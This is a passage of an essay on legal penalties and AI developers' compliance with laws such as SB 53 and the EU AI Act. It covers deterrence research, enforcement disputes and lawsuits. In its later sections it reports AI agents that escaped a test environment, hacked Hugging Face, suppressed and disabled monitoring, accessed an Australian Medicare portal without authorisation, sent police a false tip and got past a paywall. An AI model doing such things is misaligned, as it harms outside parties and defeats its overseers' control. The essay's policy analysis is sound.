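OpenAI earns money at a similar pace. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that the company's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, but cautions that this is an informal measure, which can project a year's sales from a single month or even a single day. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million every ten to eleven minutes.

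SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation but does not specify how to count violations. A court that counted each day of a breach as a separate violation could impose much more than $1 million, but it would have to find more than fifty violations for the total to exceed the $50 million in the illustration. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk partly by property damage of more than $1 billion, a thousand times the cap for one violation.

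California legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a similar cut in New York, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes the lower New York penalties to pressure from the governor and calls the stakes "modest". These cuts probably mattered less to the largest developers than they appear to, since a company with $50 million to gain from breaking the law would have paid $10 million or $30 million too.

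An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made more difference. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the bill would have capped penalties at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

The European penalty is the only one of the four that grows with the company, but its cap depends on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind a company that is growing fast. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate for a full year, the cap on a fine imposed in 2026 would be about $170 million. The cap on a fine imposed in 2027 will be at least $1 billion, because the company took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The actual fine may be lower, since the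 Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding documents or refusing access to a model, which should make breaches harder to hide and so raise p as well as F.

Even a $1 billion fine may not deter a company as large as Anthropic. The $50 million in the illustration is less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue. If a month's delay cost a company of that size a tenth of the month's revenue, skipping the delay would save it about $570 million, and a $1 billion fine would deter it only if the chance of paying the full amount were above 57%.

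A small fine can be enough when a duty costs little to perform. California's legislators declared in SB 53 that the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the bill and wrote that the bill's requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If a company would publish a document anyway, G is close to zero and a $1 million penalty is enough. But the same penalty also applies to the duty to follow the framework, and following it becomes expensive when it requires the company to delay a valuable release.

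### A price and a sanction

Becker's formula does not distinguish a fine from a fee. Robert Cooter, an American scholar of law and economics, drew that distinction in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is money people must pay to do something the law permits, such as a congestion charge, while a sanction is a burden the law imposes for doing what it forbids, such as a fine for drunk driving.

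Cooter advised lawmakers to set a price when they can measure the harm an activity does but don't know how much of the activity there should be. He recommended sanctions when they know what conduct is acceptable but can't measure the harm of departing from it. By this standard, severe risks from AI seem to call for sanctions. Nobody can reliably measure the harm from skipping a test for dangerous capabilities, but a legislature can decide that developers must run one.

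A sanction makes the cost of an action jump at the point where it becomes unlawful. If the jump is big enough, people obey the law, and moderate changes in its size barely affect their behavior. If the jump is small compared with the gain, a company breaks the law and pays, as delivery firms do with parking tickets in New York, and the penalty becomes in practice a price for something the legislature meant to forbid.

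Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, writing about takeovers in 1982, argued that managers "not only may but also should violate the rules when it is profitable". They meant economic regulation, not violent crime, and their argument depends on the legislature having set the fine at the right level. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, take the opposite view. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, whose coal mine had exploded and killed 29 people, the judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors breach their duty to the company if they knowingly have it break the law for profit, even if the profit exceeds the fine.

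### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence that a fine can turn into a price comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a twenty-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. In week five, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. The other four announced nothing. In week seventeen, the six centres dropped the fine.

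The six centres each averaged 8 late arrivals a week before the fine and over 16 while it was in force, with most of the increase coming in the first few weeks. After the fine ended, they averaged almost 19. The average at the four centres without a fine fell gradually from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini explain the rise in lateness more by what parents learned from the fine than by guilt. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they came late too often, and might have feared that the centre would exclude their child. They learned from the fine that the worst outcome was 10 shekels. They still knew this after the fine ended, which also explains why lateness stayed high. People usually retell the study as a story about guilt, in which parents who had felt bad about imposing on a teacher now felt they were buying an extra service.

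The experiment is a poor guide to corporations in several respects. The fine was tiny compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, late parents were certain to be noticed, and the study covered only one part of one city. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness. When a French city later fined late parents, lateness fell. Its fine looked like a sanction because the city explained it by the burden on staff, scaled it to the length of the delay and the parents' income, and could exclude the child as a last resort.

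The point about information probably applies to companies better than the point about guilt. In July 2019, Facebook's shares rose on news that it would pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. The fine was by far the largest of its kind and equalled about 9% of the previous year's revenue, but investors had apparently feared something worse. A published cap of $1 million could reassure a developer in the same way. SB 53 reduces this danger somewhat by stating that its duties add to those under other laws, so a breach could cost more than $1 million. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic paid $450 million as an instalment of its settlement with authors over the copying of their books.

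### What punishment does to large companies

Prosecutors often choose not to seek convictions of large companies. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the American law professor Brandon Garrett collected more than 250 agreements that federal prosecutors had made with companies since 2001. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them after a few years if the company pays, cooperates and reforms. Garrett found that in about two-thirds of the cases he collected, the government prosecuted no employees or officers.

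Prosecutors defend such agreements by pointing to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its indictment in 2002, putting thousands of innocent employees out of work. The fear of another such collapse seems exaggerated. Gabriel Markoff, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), looked for publicly traded companies that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none.

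In 2021 the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement that year over two crashes of its 737 Max, which killed 346 people. Prosecutors concluded in 2024 that it had broken the agreement. A judge rejected the plea deal that followed, and the department decided not to prosecute. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, although he made clear that he disagreed with dropping it.

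These cases show that a company can survive a broken promise to prosecutors, but they can't show whether penalties generally work. A bank with 200,000 employees will produce more offences than a small firm even if both take the law equally seriously, and nobody sees the offences that a penalty prevented. Studies that compare similar companies are more informative and more encouraging.

Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine in a state cut violations there by about two-thirds the following year. Almost all of the effect came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to fine, which raised their estimate of p in the formula. Warnings without fines had no detectable effect.

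Publicity can have a similar effect. The American workplace safety agency used to issue a press release when a penalty exceeded a cutoff of about $40,000. Matthew Johnson, in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), compared penalties just above and just below the cutoff, which were almost identical except for the press release. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry had 73% fewer violations. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction.

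Inspections also work without large fines. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety inspectors had chosen at random, and found that injuries there fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that were not chosen. A systematic review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues (2016) found little consistent effect from single measures, such as punishment alone, and better results where regulators combined regular inspections with penalties and advice.

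There are many paper mills and factories, so fining one warns hundreds of others, and the gain from a typical violation is small. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, however, and each may think its own case is unique. SB 53 provides for reports to the state but not for routine inspections, which helped secure compliance elsewhere.

A court order can change a rich company's behavior when a fine would not, because the company can't buy permission to disobey it. Apple had charged its commission on purchases made through outside links for over a year when, in April 2025, a judge held it in contempt, barred the commission and referred the company to prosecutors. Apple, which could easily have afforded a fine, changed its rules within days. An appeals court later let it seek some commission but upheld the contempt finding.

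### Fines that shrink or never arrive

The fine a company pays often differs from the one in the headlines. In 2019 Britain's data-protection regulator announced plans to fine British Airways £183 million over a theft of customers' data. In 2020 it reduced the fine to £20 million after hearing the airline's arguments and considering the pandemic. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, but the EU's highest court upheld the annulment of that fine in 2024. The AI Act gives the same court power to cancel, reduce or increase fines on AI developers.

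Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. By the middle of 2025 it had announced about €4 billion in fines and collected well under 1% of that. The companies had appealed, and under Irish law the regulator can't collect until the courts have finished. The companies may well end up paying some of those fines in full, but a company that holds on to several hundred million euros for five years has in effect received a cheap loan.

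Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the internet, shows how collection can fail altogether. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million between 2022 and 2024. The privacy group noyb reported in October 2025 that Clearview had ignored the fines. The company has no office in Europe and disputes that European law applies to it. A frontier developer with millions of paying European customers could not ignore fines so easily, because authorities could seize its revenue there.

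### Why companies obey when the fine is small

If companies counted only the statutory fine as the penalty in Becker's formula, they would break rules that carry small fines far more often than they do. A breach has other costs, and for a listed company these can be much larger than the fine.

Customers and investors impose some of the penalties for breaking the law. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists lost public goodwill alongside the fine as a risk of breaching SB 53. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators had caught misstating their accounts, and found that the companies lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through all legal penalties combined.

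Not every kind of wrongdoing leads to reputational losses. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that when companies broke environmental laws, their market value fell by only about the amount of the legal penalties. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) found that British financial firms suffered reputational losses of nearly nine times their fines when they had cheated customers or investors, but none when they had harmed third parties. Customers stop buying from a company that might cheat them, but they have less reason to leave one that endangers strangers. This is a problem for AI safety laws, since most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not the developer's customers. A developer that misled businesses about the security of their own data should expect a much larger reputational loss than one that skipped a test for biological weapons.

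Listing on a stock exchange adds a duty not to mislead investors. Anthropic's prospectus set out risks ranging from its conflict with the Trump administration to AI systems acting on their own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). If a listed developer falsely claims to follow its safety framework, shareholders can sue over the fall in the share price when the truth comes out. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall is $10 billion, ten thousand times SB 53's penalty cap.

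But accurate disclosure can still be too reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Shareholders also have limited power over some companies. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by its founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. This structure could protect managers who give up revenue for safety, but it would equally protect managers who ignored shareholders worried about a breach. OpenAI is still private and has to disclose much less to the public.

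Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the insurance business for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers of directors and officers did very little to monitor the conduct of the companies they covered. Insurance can also weaken the pressure from shareholder lawsuits. When Boeing's directors settled one over the 737 Max for $237.5 million in 2021, their insurers paid. An insurer that thinks AI is too risky can exclude it from the policy, which protects the insurer without making the developer any more careful.

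Employees see breaches before anyone else. Jaron Wilde (2017) found that companies whose employees had reported them to the authorities became less likely than similar companies to misstate their accounts, and the effect lasted at least two years. SB 53 forbids retaliation and makes large developers provide an anonymous channel for reports. But its new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the legislature removed contractors from the protected group. Skilled researchers can also threaten to leave, but they often own shares in the company and may not want to slow it down. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he did.

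Personal liability punishes the people who make the decision. In another study of misstated accounts, Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that 93% of the individuals whom regulators held responsible had lost their jobs by the end of the case. Massey Energy's former chief executive spent a year in prison for conspiring to break mine safety rules. An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so the company's wealth doesn't weaken the deterrent. But prosecutors have to prove what a particular person knew, which is difficult in a large organisation. And in California, New York and Illinois, the civil penalties for breaching a safety framework fall on the developer, not its executives.

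Companies may also behave well to avoid a stricter law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) found that American factories cut toxic emissions more in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and interpreted this as an attempt to head off regulation. This motive lasts only while a stricter law is a real possibility. It weakens if the industry expects to block new statutes or to have Congress override them, and a federal law could pre-empt SB 53 too.

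All of these pressures make a breach less attractive, but a big enough gain can still outweigh them. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Executives who believe that about their own company are weighing a fine, a bad month for the share price and some resignations against the loss of the whole business. They may also expect their rivals to take the same risk, in which case customers and staff who disapprove will have nowhere better to go.

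## Have AI developers obeyed the laws that apply to them?

The clearest ruling against a frontier developer concerns pirated books and led to a $1.5 billion settlement. Accusations about safety are newer and much less well established. Most come from one watchdog group or from state attorneys general, and the companies deny them. OpenAI faces more of these accusations than its rivals, partly because the most serious known incident involved its models.

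### A framework the developer writes for itself

SB 53 lets each large developer decide most of what goes into its safety framework, then requires the developer to follow it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project, thinks this is a very low standard, because a company can adopt almost any plan and change it later, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI twice, in February 2026 and again in September, of failing to meet even that standard.

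The February complaint was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman had called it the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework required special safeguards meant to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

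OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

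OpenAI wrote the rule, and it published its narrower reading on the day the rule would first have constrained it. That looks like the disputes that other companies with good lawyers manufacture. But OpenAI may have intended this reading from the start, and only the drafting history, which an attorney general could subpoena, would settle the question. SB 53 also excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That exception covers only statements, so if a court rejected OpenAI's reading, the company could have broken its framework without having lied about it.

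Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for penalties under SB 53. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The September complaint is simpler. In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which Conduct Atlas (2026), a tracker of company policies, describes as explaining how OpenAI's practices fit SB 53 and European rules. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to assign each risk a tier from one to three, with particular precautions for each tier. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6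 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no tiers.

OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. The Midas Project points out that the framework has no category for loss of control, the risk OpenAI had been warning about all summer.

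This complaint is stronger than the first because it doesn't depend on how capable a model is. Anyone can see from the reports that the tiers are missing. OpenAI might have assigned them privately, and it could argue that its framework promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them. That defence would create another problem, because SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of the risk assessments made under its framework whenever it releases a new frontier model.

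The omission is also odd if companies break rules only when they benefit from it, because writing "tier two" in a report takes almost no effort. Perhaps the staff who write OpenAI's safety reports were still working from the older document. Or perhaps nobody wanted to publish a loss-of-control tier weeks after the company had lost control of its models.

OpenAI could have avoided both disputes by changing its framework first. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Other developers have loosened their safety policies openly. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Critics attacked the decision, but a developer does not violate SB 53 by announcing a weaker policy and then following it.

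### The incident that SB 53 missed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its experimental models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California later alleged that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it days later.

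California said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires a developer to report loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion hurt nobody physically. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but that category is limited to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

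One category of reportable incident under SB 53 requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some later events look closer to this category. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed an incident report about this, because SB 53 keeps these reports out of the public record.

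On the state's own reading, OpenAI did not breach its reporting duty in July because it had no such duty. The legislature left a gap so wide that a company can avoid reporting without clever legal arguments. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, says that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked California to strengthen the law a month after the incident. The changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to tighten security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be needed but would also burden smaller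 competitors. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that young companies often can't absorb compliance costs. Whatever OpenAI's motives, its proposal would have covered the kind of failure it had just had.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of SB 53's first year, treats the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check the developers' claims. Ziosi concludes that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. That recommendation seems right but rather mild, given that the year's most important incident fell outside the reporting rule.

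### From letters to a lawsuit

The states turned to older and more general laws:

- In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation the same month.
- At the end of September California served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents and information. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state was also monitoring the rest of the industry.
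- On November 16 California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

In its announcement, Pennsylvania accuses OpenAI of having "released" the experimental model, whereas California describes agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. The difference matters because a model can do damage while it is still being tested, but much of the law on dangerous products, and a good part of SB 53, applies only once a company offers something to the public.

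California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two statutes in its caption. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision lets public officials act against conditions that endanger the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public it tested its models under strict control. During that time, he alleges, it knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and broke its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

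Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties, and give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky.

The caption does not list SB 53, although the alleged conduct, OpenAI breaking its own policies, is close to what SB 53 forbids. SB 53 could still enter the case, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. The older statutes also suit Bonta's purpose better, because a court can order a company to stop an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas OpenAI could pay SB 53's penalties without changing anything.

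OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The complaint, by contrast, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

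The accusation of stonewalling is the part of the complaint that bears most directly on whether law can bind a developer, since regulators cannot enforce much against a company that controls what they see. It is also among the easier accusations to check, because a judge can compare the subpoena with what OpenAI handed over. Companies often object that a subpoena is too broad, and they are entitled to, so a thin response in October is not yet defiance. OpenAI would be defying the law if it refused a court order to produce the documents.

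The nuisance claim is harder to predict. California cities and counties won a public nuisance case against lead paint manufacturers, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but an Orange County judge rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers two years later. OpenAI can say that it has fixed the test environment and that the danger has passed, but Bonta says in the complaint that similar incidents came to light afterwards.

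Four advocacy groups had filed a broader suit a few days before California's. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, of developing systems they cannot control. Its examples include Anthropic models sending Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and getting past a paywall to reach Georgia vote-count data. These incidents support OpenAI's point that it is not alone.

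The private suit looks legally weaker than the state's. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge, which is a difficult requirement for nonprofits worried about the future. The complaint also relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that there is about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Such warnings show that executives knew of a danger, but the groups still have to show which law the companies broke.

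### Telling Australia in September

One incident in these complaints happened before the intrusion at Hugging Face. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

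The delay did not clearly break any law. Australia's data breach scheme requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and in this case that organisation was the victim. The scheme rests on the assumption that intruders will not report themselves, which is reasonable for criminals but odd for a company that has a press office and a compliance department.

How badly the delay reflects on OpenAI depends on when its staff learned of the breach. If they found it only while searching old records after July, OpenAI was monitoring its agents poorly. If they knew in June, OpenAI withheld the news from a foreign government for about three months.

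### Florida's suit and OpenAI's promises

States had begun suing OpenAI before any of this came out. Florida was the first, suing on June 1, 2026, over the harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts: four for deceptive or unfair business conduct, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, and the profits from the alleged misconduct, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It also wants a court order to stop OpenAI from collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

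The Florida Attorney General is also trying to make Altman personally liable for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful" conduct. To succeed, Florida would have to show what Altman himself knew and did. The product liability counts may matter more. If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, Florida might win by showing that its design was defective, even if OpenAI had been careful.

By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The states allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Attorneys general are usually elected and gain from suing an unpopular company, so the number of suits is poor evidence of how many laws OpenAI broke. The suits do show that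 these officials don't consider the company too powerful to sue.

OpenAI had also made promises to California. It began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so it needed California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. They agreed in October 2025, on conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
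- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the company's mission, and must set aside what shareholders would earn.
- A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow it to release.
- OpenAI stays in California.

California had leverage because OpenAI wanted something the state could obstruct. The conditions are therefore a better example of legal constraint than SB 53's duty to publish a framework, which the large developers already mostly satisfied. OpenAI originally wanted to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the idea in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general.

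The conditions have since been less useful. The power to halt a release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the models. The directors' duty to think only of the mission is very hard to police, because outsiders see the decisions but almost never the reasons for them. In November, Bonta named the foundation as a defendant alongside the company, so the body meant to guard the mission must now answer for the company's conduct.

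### xAI goes to court, and to Memphis

Another California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they trained on. The summary must include 12 categories of information (Goodwin, 2026). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It argued that the law violated the Constitution by taking the company's property and forcing it to speak.

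California answered that the law doesn't require anyone to reveal trade secrets and asks only for factual and commercial information, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). In March the judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he found xAI's argument relied too heavily on generalisations and hypotheticals about the industry. The dispute then went to an appeals court, where the Open Markets Institute joined a brief defending the law. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued in April to block Colorado's AI Act.

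xAI asked a judge to strike down California's AI training data transparency law (AB2013), and in March the judge ruled against it. Even if its arguments were bad, xAI was not disregarding the law by challenging it, because it left the decision to a court. It would have been disregarding the law only if it had ignored the duty to disclose after failing to get that duty suspended. Sokhansanj (2026) reports in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic, which train on much the same kinds of data, posted their disclosures and did not sue. Their compliance suggests that the law is bearable, though complying also carried little risk, since a high-level summary doesn't give competitors much to work with.

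xAI took a different approach to air pollution. In 2024 it built a huge data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines that it installed without air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, counted as many as 35 turbines from aerial photographs and said that xAI was violating the Clean Air Act. xAI's defence, which local officials accepted, was that the turbines were temporary and needed no permit if they stayed for less than a year.

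In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule rejecting the idea that portable turbines are exempt from the ordinary requirements. By then the data center had been running for well over a year. xAI had meanwhile put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, again without the usual permits, and in February the NAACP gave notice that it would sue over those too.

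When the county issued the permit, no court had ruled that xAI broke the law in Memphis, and the exemption it relied on was at least arguable until the federal agency rejected it. But while xAI asked a court first in its training-data case, in Memphis it ran the turbines on its own reading of the rules, and people living nearby breathed the exhaust while officials considered the question. A permit issued afterwards does not undo that exposure, and a company racing to train a model would probably accept a fine in exchange for the time it gained.

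xAI also faces a California investigation over Grok's generation of sexual images of real people without their consent, which The American Bazaar mentions. The company restricted the feature in January 2026, after an international outcry. Regulators in several countries were already asking questions by then, so fear of the law may have played some part, along with embarrassment.

### Pirated books

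The court record is much fuller on copyright. In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, decided most of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by three authors. He held that training a model on books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. But he ruled against Anthropic for downloading more than seven million books from pirate sites and keeping them in a permanent library.

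A jury would have decided the damages. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, and the case covered roughly half a million works, so the maximum was about $75 billion, enough to ruin Anthropic at the time. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work, and admitted no liability. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would take in that much revenue in eight days.

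According to Judge Alsup's findings, Anthropic's staff had grown uneasy about the pirated books for legal reasons. In 2024, before the authors sued, the company began buying millions of printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. It spent many millions of dollars on this even though it already had free copies on its servers. The law had therefore changed what Anthropic did, but only in part, because the company also kept the pirated copies.

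Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case. Meta had also taken books from pirate sites. The authors who sued lost because they produced too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria said that he had not declared Meta's conduct lawful, and that in many circumstances training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal. A separate claim, that Meta had passed pirated books on to others while downloading them, went forward.

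Anthropic and Meta used books from the same sort of source, but Anthropic paid $1.5 billion while Meta won most of its case. Counting only adverse judgments would class Anthropic as a law-breaker and Meta as law-abiding, but that difference reflects the work of the lawyers for the authors who sued more than the conduct of the two companies. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in the lyrics of nine songs that its models had memorised, a decision that OpenAI could appeal.

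Whether training on copyrighted works is lawful is still an open question, and companies that take one side of it are not showing contempt for the law. Downloading books from a pirate site is much harder to defend, because the developers could have bought them, as Anthropic later did.

### Europe's first months of enforcement

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy on copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules until August 2, 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

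Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It was entitled to refuse because the Act lets companies prove compliance by other means, but the Act still binds it. Meta's refusal makes its conduct harder to judge, because outsiders have no agreed list of commitments to compare it with.

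Signing the code takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that a company will behave well. But the code is stricter than SB 53 in one respect that mattered in 2026. It commits signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within days, even if no one is injured. It is uncertain whether this commitment applied to the Hugging Face incident, because the Act regulates models on the European market and OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

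Four months is very little time for a European case. The Commission opened proceedings against Musk's social network X under a different law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At that speed, an investigation opened on the first possible day would not produce a fine until the summer of 2028, so the absence of a fine before then would not be evidence that developers were complying.

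### Compliance that cost something

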